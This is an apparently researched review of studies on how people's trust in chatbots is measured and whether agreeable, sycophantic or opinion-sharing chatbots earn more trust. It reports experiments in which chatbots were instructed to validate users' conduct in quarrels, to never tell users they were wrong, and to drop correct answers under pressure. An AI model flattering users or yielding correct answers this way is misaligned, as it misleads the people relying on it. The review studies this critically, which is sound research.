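Shared opinions can also affect ratings of reliability. People who have a good overall impression of someone often rate that person's specific qualities more highly, which psychologists call a halo effect. A user who likes a chatbot's politics might excuse a wrong date as a slip, but take the same error from one whose politics they dislike as a sign of incompetence. A halo effect could explain the high correlations between subscales, but they could also arise because people reasonably expect a carefully built chatbot to be both honest and competent.

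Scharowski and colleagues provide some evidence that trust scores measure more than good feeling. They also asked participants about positive emotions, which averaged 2.65 out of 5 after the accurate chatbot and 2.36 after the inaccurate one. That difference is about 7% of the range of possible scores, compared with 43% for trust. But being in a good mood is not the same as liking the chatbot, and the inaccurate chatbot's errors were obvious. In a discussion of tax policy, where participants can check very little, their overall impression of the chatbot may affect trust scores more.

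### What reviewers criticise and recommend

Many scales don't keep to one definition of trust. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, object that scales often mix trust as an attitude with trust as an intention. For example, a participant preparing for a debate may intend to use a chatbot that shares her opinion because it supplies good arguments, without believing that its facts are right. Kohn and colleagues add that researchers often confuse trust with its causes, such as the perception that a system is competent. Malle and Ullman describe their MDMT as a measure of perceived trustworthiness.

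McGrath and colleagues report that Kohn and colleagues found 30 different scales, but that researchers most often wrote their own questions, many of them a single item. This makes results hard to compare. Kohn and colleagues recommend that researchers who need a short measure take items from a validated scale. Even small changes to a scale carry a risk. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the questionnaire they use, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". They advise checking the scale again after any such change.

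They also recommend reporting trust and distrust on the Jian scale as two separate scores. Researchers should not simply aim for the highest trust score and the lowest distrust score. In *Trust in automated vehicles*, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) criticise researchers who still try to maximise trust whatever the technology, and argue that the goal should be calibrated trust. None of the four scales can measure calibrated trust by itself.

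Reviewers disagree about whether a single question is enough to measure trust. Scharowski and colleagues generally advise against using one, because researchers seldom test such questions properly. Malle and Ullman think one question can be enough if it names the task, as in "Do you trust X to do Y?"

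## Do people act on the trust they report?

A questionnaire records how much people say they trust a chatbot, but not whether they would follow its advice. To measure this reliance, researchers often use the judge-advisor system. A participant (the judge) answers a question, sees advice from a person or a machine, and then keeps or changes the answer.

When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate how far the participant moved towards the advice:

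weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a student thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1850, and a chatbot tells her 1870. If she changes her answer to 1855, she has moved 5 of the 20 years between her answer and the chatbot's, so the weight is 5/20, or 0.25. It would be 0 if she kept her first answer and 1 if she adopted the chatbot's.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, participants moved 32% of the way towards advice when the description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

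The weight people give to recommendations also changes with the accuracy they see for themselves. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 89 participants estimated how much of a display was blue or orange. They then saw a computer's recommendation, answered again and learned the correct figure. The average weight was 0.57 while the recommendations were accurate. It fell to 0.32 when the recommendations became less accurate than the participants' own first answers, and recovered only to 0.46 when the recommendations were accurate again.

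A low weight doesn't always mean low trust, though. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reports that people discount advice partly because they are confident in their first answer. A historian who is sure of the canal's date may ignore a chatbot that she would consult about chemistry. People who respond to advice differently can also have the same average weight. Someone who ignores the advice seven times in ten and adopts it fully the other three has an average of 0.3, and so does someone who moves 30% of the way toward it every time.

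### When the advice matches the first answer

If the chatbot also tells the student 1850, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Weight on advice therefore can't measure reliance on an advisor who fully agrees, even though that reliance may be heavy. For example, the student might have planned to look up the date but instead put the wrong year in her essay because the chatbot confirmed it.

Advice that is close to a person's own answer causes a similar problem. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people were much more likely to keep their first answer when the advice was close to it. Keeping the first answer counts as giving the advice zero weight, yet close advice raised people's confidence more than distant advice did. If the chatbot says 1852 and the student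 keeps her answer of 1850, her score is the same as if she had dismissed the chatbot as useless.

The score also becomes erratic when the advice is very close to the first answer, because a slight slip in the second answer can double the score or make it negative. In the colour experiment, 26% of scores were below 0 or above 1, which Love and colleagues attribute largely to imprecise mouse movements.

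These are serious drawbacks for research on opinion agreement. A researcher comparing an agreeing chatbot with a disagreeing one would have to leave out the cases of complete agreement. Some studies don't collect such cases at all. *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, which used yes-or-no decisions, gave participants advice only when it differed from their first answer.

Researchers can partly solve this by asking people how confident they are before and after the advice. They also need a group that answers twice without advice, since confidence may rise just from thinking about the question again.

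### Switching, delegating, checking and paying

Many questions have no numerical answer, so researchers count other behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. Eight reported how often participants' final answers matched the AI's, and eight reported how often participants switched answers after seeing the advice.

The first of these measures can make a chatbot that shares the user's views look more influential than it is. Suppose a user answers 20 yes-or-no questions with each of two chatbots. Her initial answers match the first chatbot's on 12 questions, and she switches to its answer on 4 of the other 8, so they end up agreeing on 80%. Her initial answers match the second chatbot's on 18 questions, and she switches on 1 of the other 2, so they end up agreeing on 95%. With each chatbot, she switched on half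 of the questions where they initially disagreed.

Newer measures also take account of who was right. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Both measures exclude questions on which the person and the AI initially agreed. An older approach counts keeping a wrong answer that the AI shares as over-reliance, even though the person might have kept it without any advice.

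Other behaviour has its own rival explanations:

| What the user does | What it may show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the chatbot's answer | Trust in its advice | Little confidence in her own answer, or a persuasive argument |
| Hands it a whole task | Trust in its ability | Lack of time, or dislike of the task |
| Doesn't check its sources | Trust in its accuracy | Checking takes effort, or she already knows the answer |
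| Chooses to use it again | Trust based on experience | Habit, convenience or enjoyment |
| Pays for it | Trust that it is worth having | Speed, extra features or a liking for flattery |

Kohn and colleagues add that people may follow a machine because they are badly trained, and may rely more on themselves when the risk is high. They recommend combining behavioural measures with questionnaires to show how much of the behaviour reflects trust.

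Repeat use is especially hard to interpret when a chatbot shares the user's opinions. *Psychology of advisor choice* points out that people may favour an agreeing advisor because they take agreement as a sign of accuracy, or simply because they prefer agreement. Users would return in either case, so repeat use alone doesn't show whether they think the chatbot is accurate.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that records of real conversations show what users type next but little of what they believe or later decide. For example, a user who asks for a source may distrust the answer or may need something to cite. These records therefore don't settle whether people act on the trust they report.

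### Citations that few people checked

The philosopher Annette Baier's work suggests that trusting someone involves monitoring them less. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to chatbots in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. In March 2024, they asked 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT and were cut to at most three sentences.

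The researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations. Some participants got web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, and others got random pages from the results for earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants could see its web address by hovering over it.

Answers with no citations had an average rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for those with one and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five was too small to be statistically reliable. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but they estimate that these added only about 0.13 points, while relevant citations added about 0.39. Their comparison of the three averages treated some 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so it probably overstates how certain the differences are.

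Participants checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10%. The answers whose citations they checked tended to get lower trust ratings. When people checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, which was not reliably different from the rating for answers with no citations.

The lower ratings could mean that sceptical people check more, or that people trust an answer less once they have seen its sources. The researchers compared ratings before and after each check. They had expected trust to fall after someone discovered a random citation, but the ratings of later answers didn't change significantly. Checking therefore didn't seem to damage trust in the chatbot as a whole, though it may still have lowered the rating of the checked answer.

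"Checking" here meant only moving the mouse over a number, which people can do by accident. Of those who saw five citations, 58% did so at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Some of that difference may come from having more numbers on the screen. People who saw a web address also may not have read the page to find out whether it supported the answer.

Political questions got ratings about 0.31 points higher than other questions. Ding and colleagues suggest that participants phrased them in line with their existing beliefs and so got answers they liked. The higher ratings would then be an effect of agreement, but nobody recorded the participants' opinions on those questions or whether the answers matched them.

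### Low trust and heavy reliance

Some studies find that people who say they trust a machine more also use it more, according to Love and colleagues, but others find large gaps between reported trust and use. *Towards a Trust Reliance Paradox?* (Schmitt, Wambsganss and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known gap involving a conversational assistant. The study's 156 participants answered multiple-choice comprehension questions with the assistant's help. They reported trusting it less when its advice was wrong, but still changed their answers to match that advice.

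When participants were told how accurate the assistant was, both trust and reliance rose among those who got wrong advice and fell among those who got correct advice.

A person's trust in an assistant can fall and still exceed their confidence in their own answer, so they may keep following it. For example, a participant who rates the assistant three out of seven may rate their own guess only two. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment consistent with this explanation. Participants rated an always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but followed it on 61% of the final questions, which were the ones they had been least sure about.

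*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task affect how much people rely on AI systems, but not how much they trust them. Someone's trust score after easy questions may therefore poorly predict how much they will rely on the system for hard ones.

Sometimes people rely on a source because it is easy to approach. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI and mentioned its false statements, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, which the study attributes partly to social barriers to asking them. A student may trust her professor's explanation more than a chatbot's and still ask the chatbot because she is less worried about being judged for the question.

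Whether behaviour or reported trust matters more depends on what researchers want to know. Love and colleagues give the example of a radiographer who uses a machine to help diagnose tumours. The patient's treatment depends on the diagnosis, whatever the radiographer thinks of the machine. But a researcher who wants to know whether people believe a chatbot is honest has to ask them.

### Warning labels on a sycophantic chatbot

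If people follow a chatbot because they trust it, a warning that lowers their trust should also reduce its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people who had been in a dispute, for instance over excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. Each person sent a chatbot eight messages about their own dispute.

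The chatbot was sycophantic in every conversation. Its hidden instructions were to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and not to suggest steps such as apologising unless the user asked about them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the chat window:

- no label
- a banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human"
- a sycophancy warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
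- the same warning, with a further sentence about harm to people's relationships and wellbeing

Afterwards, participants rated their trust on the second version of the MDMT. They also rated how much they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, do something to improve the situation or change something about themselves. The researchers combined the last three ratings into a score for willingness to repair the relationship.

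The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on any outcome. The table shows how the two sycophancy warnings changed average scores compared with no label. Changes are in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary from person to person. If moral trust scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the MDMT's 0-to-7 scale, a change of −0.18 would be a drop of about a quarter of a point.

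| Outcome | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust (MDMT) | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust (MDMT) | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

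The longer warning also lowered ratings of reply quality. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence on them. They add that labels, which lawmakers have proposed for chatbots, could give "a false sense of protection".

The evidence for a gap is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The warnings changed trust only slightly, and their estimated effect on people's belief that they were in the right was nearly as large as their effect on performance trust. Before the experiment, the researchers chose 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. Of the four effects in the last two rows, the results rule out an improvement of that size only for the longer warning's effect on willingness to repair the relationship. In the other three cases, the warnings may have helped a little or not at all.

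The last two outcomes are also things people said, not things they did. Nobody followed the participants to see who apologised.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations for why a warning might lower people's trust in a chatbot without reducing its influence on them. The warning labels did not change how understood, validated and cared for people felt, and those feelings may be what sways them. People also tend to think a bias affects others more than themselves, so a user might accept that the chatbot flatters people in general but still believe it was right about her own quarrel.

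## Do agreeable chatbots get higher trust ratings than objective ones?

Everyone in the warning-label experiment talked with a sycophantic chatbot, so it can't show whether people trust such a chatbot more than an objective one, which judges their claims on the merits. Three other studies compared more and less agreeable chatbots directly, and their results at first seem to conflict. In one, people trusted an ordinary chatbot more than an objective one, but making the chatbot more sycophantic did not increase their trust further. In another, people trusted a sycophantic chatbot more than a critical one. In the third, people found a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than an ordinary one.

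### Four personas of one model

Naveed and Fain gave the same language model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. The objective persona had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, point out mistakes and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The soft-sycophantic persona had to start by agreeing and raise any concerns gently. The hard-sycophantic persona could never tell users they were wrong. The baseline persona had no added instructions and so behaved like an ordinary chatbot.

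In the opinion study, 200 Americans were randomly assigned to one persona each. They discussed stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, they rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including "I trusted the information and reasoning provided by the LLM".

Trust averaged 3.73 for the objective persona and 4.26 for the baseline. After adjusting for the topic and for participants' initial opinion on it, their confidence and their familiarity with the topic, the objective persona scored 0.518 points lower than the baseline. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.253 to 0.782 points. Participants also found the objective persona less respectful and less satisfying than each of the other three.

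The sycophantic personas did no better than the baseline, which had the highest average trust and satisfaction of the four. Naveed and Fain suggest that this is partly because the baseline was already very agreeable. Their tests of the personas on standard sets of questions support this:

| Test | Objective | Baseline | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated the user | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
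| Accepted the user's assumptions without question | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Told both sides of a quarrel that they were not in the wrong | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Answered general-knowledge questions correctly | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Gave a correct final answer under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |

In the pressure test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the chatbot's answer to a question. These questions and the general-knowledge ones came from different sets, so the last two rows can't be compared with each other.

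The four personas had about the same knowledge, but the objective one was better at keeping a correct answer when someone argued against it. How much more trustworthy it was therefore depended on the user. A student who asks for the boiling point of ethanol and accepts the reply would probably do equally well with any of the four, but one who confidently states a wrong figure would be much better off with the objective persona.

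The accuracy scores and the trust ratings came from different tasks. Participants never saw the questions used to test accuracy, and the policies they discussed had no answer key. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they therefore can't tell whether people would prefer less accurate replies in a real conversation.

The objective persona's tone may also have lowered trust in it. It was instructed to skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point, while both sycophantic personas had to be warm. Eder and colleagues varied how outgoing their chatbot was separately from its stance, but in this study tone and agreement changed together. There is some evidence that the objective persona challenged people, since participants became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% with the baseline.

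### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) made a starker comparison, between a chatbot that told users they had behaved well in a quarrel and one that told them they had behaved badly. The paper reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States.

Two of the experiments used written scenarios. Participants imagined being in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are at fault. Forum readers had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum's verdict. In one of these experiments, the researchers also told half of the participants that a person had written the reply, although AI had written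 all of the replies.

In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbots' hidden instructions are in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title. The sycophantic chatbot had to treat the user's actions as justified, while the other had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The warning-label experiment later reused the wording of the sycophantic instruction.

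Participants then rated the chatbot on ten items from the second version of the MDMT, six for moral trust and four for performance trust. They also rated how likely they were to use it again for similar questions. The table shows how many points higher the ratings were for the sycophantic replies. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Scenario | Scenario, reply labelled as human or AI | Own conflict, live chat |
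|---|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All nine differences are statistically significant, but the trust effects are modest. Cheng and colleagues report increases of 6–9% in trust and 13% in the likelihood of using the chatbot again. Telling participants that a person had written the reply raised moral trust by 1.09 points, more than agreement did.

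In the live chats, sycophancy raised performance trust almost as much as moral trust, even though the performance items include "meticulous" and "consistent". A halo effect could explain this, and so could users judging a chatbot's competence by whether it agrees with them. A user who is convinced that she behaved well may think that a chatbot that says so has understood the case and that one that condemns her has got it wrong.

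It is easier to tell whether the extra trust was a mistake in the scenarios than in the live chats. In the scenarios, the more trusted reply contradicted the forum's verdict, so if the forum was right, participants gave more trust to the worse advice. In the live chats, nobody judged who had been at fault. The critical chatbot had instructions to condemn participants whatever they had done, and some of them had presumably behaved well, which gave them good reason to trust it less.

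Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* says that participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that "gave it to them straight". This fairly describes the non-sycophantic replies in the scenarios, which followed the forum's reasoning. But the non-sycophantic chatbot in the live chats would have condemned even a blameless user, so it was no more objective than the sycophantic one.

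The experiments show that people trust a chatbot more when it takes their side than when it takes the other. They can't show how much of the difference comes from agreement raising trust and how much from disagreement lowering it, because there was no neutral version. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

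In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), about 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30. The decisions included sharing money with a stranger, investing, and estimating a tax bill, and most affected how much participants earned. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then decided without a chatbot, after talking with an ordinary one for up to four minutes, or after talking with a version that had an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

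This instruction made the chatbot more one-sided. On average, 77% of the considerations that the more sycophantic version raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 62% for the ordinary version. Each participant used both versions several times, so the researchers could compare the same person's ratings of the two.

After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 5 how useful the chatbot was and how much they enjoyed it. They also chose whether to have the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation, and the researchers put that choice into effect for a randomly selected 1% of participants.

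| Outcome | Overall average | Effect of extra sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.52 | −0.07 |
| Enjoyment | 3.51 | −0.03 |
| Chose the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 percentage points |

The drops in usefulness and enjoyment are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the drop in repeat choice is not. All three are tiny, too small to say that people disliked the more sycophantic chatbot. Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2, which raised usefulness by 0.18 points, nearly three times the size of the drop from the extra sycophancy. With about 10,000 conversations, the study could have detected even a small gain in approval from sycophancy, but it found none.

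Conlon and Schwardmann did not ask about trust. The closest outcome they measured was usefulness. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful, but this may have little to do with agreement. That chatbot also mentioned fewer objective facts and gave the right answer less often when there was one, so participants may simply have noticed that it helped them less.

People who decided without a chatbot had nothing to rate, so they serve only as a comparison for the effect on decisions. Compared with that group, talking with the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people who had leaned opposite ways by about 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version narrowed it by only 0.03, which is not reliably different from zero. The extra instruction therefore removed most of the chatbot's influence on decisions but hardly changed how useful people thought it was, so a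 developer who looked only at the ratings would have missed the effect.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what each study compared.

| Study | More agreeable chatbot | Less agreeable chatbot | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary | Objective | Trust, 1 to 5 | +0.52 |
| Naveed and Fain | Sycophantic | Ordinary | Trust, 1 to 5 | Not significant |
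| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Sycophantic | Critical | Performance trust, 0 to 7 | +0.43 |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic | Ordinary | Usefulness, 1 to 5 | −0.07 |

Agreeable chatbots got higher ratings than chatbots that challenged or condemned the user, but not higher than ordinary chatbots, which already agree with users a good deal. The three studies don't contradict each other, because they compared agreeable chatbots with different alternatives.

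These results give no sign that a chatbot told to condemn the user loses more trust than one told to be objective, as it would if trust fell steadily as a chatbot became more critical. The gap for the condemning chatbot in the live chats was about 6% of the range of possible scores, while the gap between the objective persona and the baseline was about 13%. These estimates are uncertain enough that the true gaps could be equal, and an average of several MDMT items may change by a different amount than the answer to a single question.

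The tasks also gave people different reasons to want agreement. In one of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, participants estimated the tax owed by an imaginary taxpayer and earned a bonus if they came within $500 of the right answer, so a chatbot that endorsed a bad guess would cost them money. Someone describing a quarrel with her sister loses no money if the chatbot wrongly agrees with her, and she may want support more than a verdict. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were also more likely to want a chatbot's help with tasks that had a correct answer than with moral ones. It is reasonable to expect agreement to raise ratings more in personal conflicts than in calculations, but testing this would require people to rate the same chatbots on both kinds of task.

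The outcome a study measures also matters, because people can want to keep talking to a chatbot for reasons other than trust. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled chatbots. One was sycophantic, one was neutral and one challenged the user's views, but all three had the same instructions about tone. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

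People who chose the agreeable chatbot were more likely to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for recognising users' strengths, but the two did not differ significantly for practical advice or new perspectives. If Cheng and colleagues' participants felt the same way, their greater willingness to return may have come more from comfort than from confidence in the advice.

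### Does approval level off?

The results so far suggest that approval rises as a chatbot goes from critical to agreeable, then flattens out. Conlon and Schwardmann propose that existing chatbots may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best.

Naveed and Fain's results fit this. Their adjusted figures imply that the hard-sycophantic persona scored only 0.03 points above the baseline for respect and 0.12 points below it for satisfaction. But each persona had only about 50 participants, and the margins of error on such comparisons are around a quarter of a point either way, so the study could have missed a modest gain. The baseline's trust rating was also already 4.26 out of 5, so the curve may have flattened partly because ratings had little room to rise.

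Conlon and Schwardmann's study avoids both weaknesses because its estimates are precise and its average ratings, about 3.5, left plenty of room for higher scores. Its main limitation is that it measured usefulness and enjoyment rather than trust, so neither study settles the question alone.

Two of Ibrahim and colleagues' results seem to contradict the idea that approval had levelled off, since sycophancy would then not be expected to help. In their choice experiment, most people chose the sycophantic chatbot. In their three-week study, people discussed personal matters every other day with one chatbot. Those assigned to the sycophantic one consistently found the conversations more helpful than those assigned to the neutral one did, and were more willing to act on its advice.

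The neutral chatbot was probably less agreeable than an ordinary one, because it had instructions to stay impartial and present several perspectives. Conlon and Schwardmann sent opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies, and every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. The whole gain from neutral to sycophantic could therefore occur by the time a chatbot is as agreeable as ordinary ones already are. This can't be checked because the experiment didn't include an ordinary chatbot.

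Trust may level off even earlier in some tasks. The reinforcing chatbot in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* did not score higher for trust than the balanced one, perhaps because the balanced chatbot could show participants arguments they would soon face in the discussion. The study had about 80 participants, too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

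Too much agreement may even reduce trust. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) tested five levels of agreement instead of two or three. About 1,000 people read scenarios about conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by an AI reply that was critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic or "hyper-sycophantic". They rated each reply for competence and for trust, which was measured with items on trustworthiness, honesty and reliability. Both ratings were highest somewhere in the middle of the range and lower towards the two ends.

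This is the most direct evidence that approval rises with sycophancy only up to a point, but the most sycophantic replies were extreme. Yu and Rau describe these hyper-sycophantic replies as effusive and deferential, and as glorifying the user's perspective. Participants may have disliked the effusive praise, not the agreement. They were also reading about imagined conflicts, and people may recognize flattery more easily when the quarrel isn't their own.

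There is therefore fairly good evidence that making an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic brings little or no extra approval, at least in short conversations about policies or practical decisions. The evidence is weaker for trust in particular, and weaker still for personal problems, where people seem to value validation most. Longer use could also lead to different results. In the three-week study, people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one.

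If approval does level off, an ordinary chatbot may not be a neutral baseline. Suppose a team adds sycophantic instructions to a commercial chatbot and finds that users trust it and the unmodified version equally. Agreement could still be raising trust in both versions, and the team would need to add a third chatbot that agrees less to find out.

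## Do people trust a chatbot more when it shares their opinions?

Eder and colleagues gave their chatbot a fixed position on an issue, so it could not change sides to please a user. Their results from 1,000 people in Britain therefore show how people respond when a chatbot happens to share their opinion.

### Five motions, two positions and two personalities

Before the conversation, each participant filled in a questionnaire on extroversion and rated four statements about one of five motions. The motions were quotas for women in leadership, space exploration as a worthwhile investment, higher taxes on the rich, the use of animals in research, and limits on free speech to prevent hate speech. The researchers combined the four ratings into an opinion score from −2 (strongly against) to 2 (strongly in favour).

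The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers randomly assigned it a position, for or against the motion, and a personality, extroverted or introverted. To check that the instructions worked, they simulated 50 conversations and had GPT-5 classify them. It identified the chatbot's position correctly in all 50 and its personality in 47.

After the conversation, participants rated the three statements of the Short Trust in Automation Scale, here from 1 to 5. For each extra point of support for the motion in their opinion score, trust rose by 0.29 points among participants whose chatbot argued for the motion and fell by 0.24 points among those whose chatbot argued against it. The paper reports these figures as correlations, but they match the slopes in its regression table, so they are better read as points of trust per point of opinion.

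The slopes have opposite signs because the opinion score measures support for the motion, not agreement with the chatbot. A strong supporter of the tax agrees with a chatbot that argues for it and disagrees with one that argues against it. The opposite signs also rule out the simpler explanation that supporters of these motions trust chatbots more in general, because trust would then have risen with support whichever side the chatbot took.

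The regression figures imply these average trust ratings:

| Participant's opinion score | Chatbot argues for the motion | Chatbot argues against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (in favour) | 3.66 | 3.18 |
| 0 (neutral) | 3.37 | 3.43 |
| −1 (against) | 3.08 | 3.67 |

Participants with an opinion trusted the chatbot that shared it about half a point more than the other one. Neutral participants trusted the two chatbots about equally, so neither position increased trust on its own.

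Eder and colleagues also compared matching opinions and matching personalities in a single analysis. Trust rose by 0.218 standard deviations for each standard deviation of opinion match. It fell slightly, by 0.069 standard deviations, for each standard deviation of personality match, which meant having a similar level of extroversion.

The questionnaire has no items about character, so sharing the chatbot's opinions must have affected how dependable it seemed to participants, not just how principled. But since nobody checked the chatbot's claims, the ratings don't show whether either the participants who agreed with it or those who disagreed misjudged its dependability.

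### People were more persuaded than they thought, or less consistent

Participants also rated how persuasive the chatbot was, and they answered the four opinion questions again after the conversation. The table shows averages calculated from the regression figures for people who started one point from neutral. The last column shows how far their opinion score moved towards the chatbot's side.

| Participant | Chatbot | Rated persuasiveness (1 to 5) | Movement towards its side |
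|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | Agreed | 3.86 | 0.00 |
| In favour | Disagreed | 3.39 | 0.32 |
| Against | Agreed | 3.89 | 0.11 |
| Against | Disagreed | 3.32 | 0.38 |

People called the agreeing chatbot more persuasive, but their opinions shifted more after talking with the disagreeing one. Eder and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be unusually good at persuading people who disagree with them, and that people find it hard to tell when an AI has influenced them. They also considered whether participants who already agreed were too close to the end of the scale to shift further, but only 3% had started at the end.

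Another explanation is regression to the mean. People seldom answer the same questions exactly the same way twice, and someone whose first score was unusually high partly by chance will tend to score nearer the average the second time. This shift looks like persuasion when the chatbot disagrees with the participant, and it hides any persuasion when the chatbot agrees.

A small drift would be enough to produce these results. Neutral participants moved about 0.2 points towards whichever side the chatbot took. Suppose both chatbots persuaded everyone by that amount, and people who started one point from neutral also drifted 0.15 points back towards neutral. They would then move 0.35 points towards a disagreeing chatbot and 0.05 towards an agreeing one, almost exactly the average changes observed. To measure the drift, the researchers would have needed a group that answered the questions twice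 without talking to a chatbot about the motion.

Such answers can be unstable. In a smaller experiment, reported in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, people talked with a chatbot about whether economic growth can help environmental protection. Afterward, 9 of the 27 people whose chatbot always agreed with them changed their stated position, for instance from "agree" to "not sure". So did 9 of the 29 whose chatbot was balanced and 16 of the 27 whose chatbot always disagreed. The disagreeing chatbot had a significantly larger effect than the balanced one, but the difference between the disagreeing and agreeing chatbots fell just short of significance.

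A disagreeing chatbot can change some people's minds while earning less of their trust, but neither experiment shows that it persuades better than an agreeing one after accounting for drift. It may also lose influence if people see it as partisan. The 2026 paper *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* reports that chatbots that seemed politically biased were less able to change people's agreement with misconceptions.

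### Similarity and attraction

Eder and colleagues had predicted the effect on trust from research on human relationships. People tend to be drawn to others whose attitudes, values and personality resemble their own, which psychologists call similarity-attraction. Donn Byrne set out the theory in *The Attraction Paradigm* in 1971. One proposed reason is that people feel understood and validated by someone who seems similar to them.

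Several of the British results fit this theory. Participants rated a chatbot that shared their opinion as more like themselves, warmer and more satisfying to talk to. When the chatbot argued for a motion, supporters of the motion also took more turns in the conversation than opponents.

But the theory is mainly about liking, not judgements of reliability. If people first came to like the chatbot and this then raised their other ratings, warmth should respond most strongly to agreement. Warmth rose by 0.26 points for each point of agreement, about the same as trust and only slightly more than competence. These similar increases are compatible with a halo effect, but they don't show that it began with liking.

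The theory also predicts that people will prefer a chatbot with a similar personality, and some earlier evidence supports this. Eder and colleagues cite work from 2000 by Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee, who found that people preferred computer personalities like their own. In a later experiment with an online restaurant-ranking system, dominant people gave better ratings to a dominant system and submissive people to a submissive one.

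The British participants did not follow this pattern. Introverts and extroverts trusted the extroverted chatbot about equally. Extroverts trusted the introverted chatbot more than introverts did, and its trust ratings rose by about 0.19 points for each point of a participant's extroversion.

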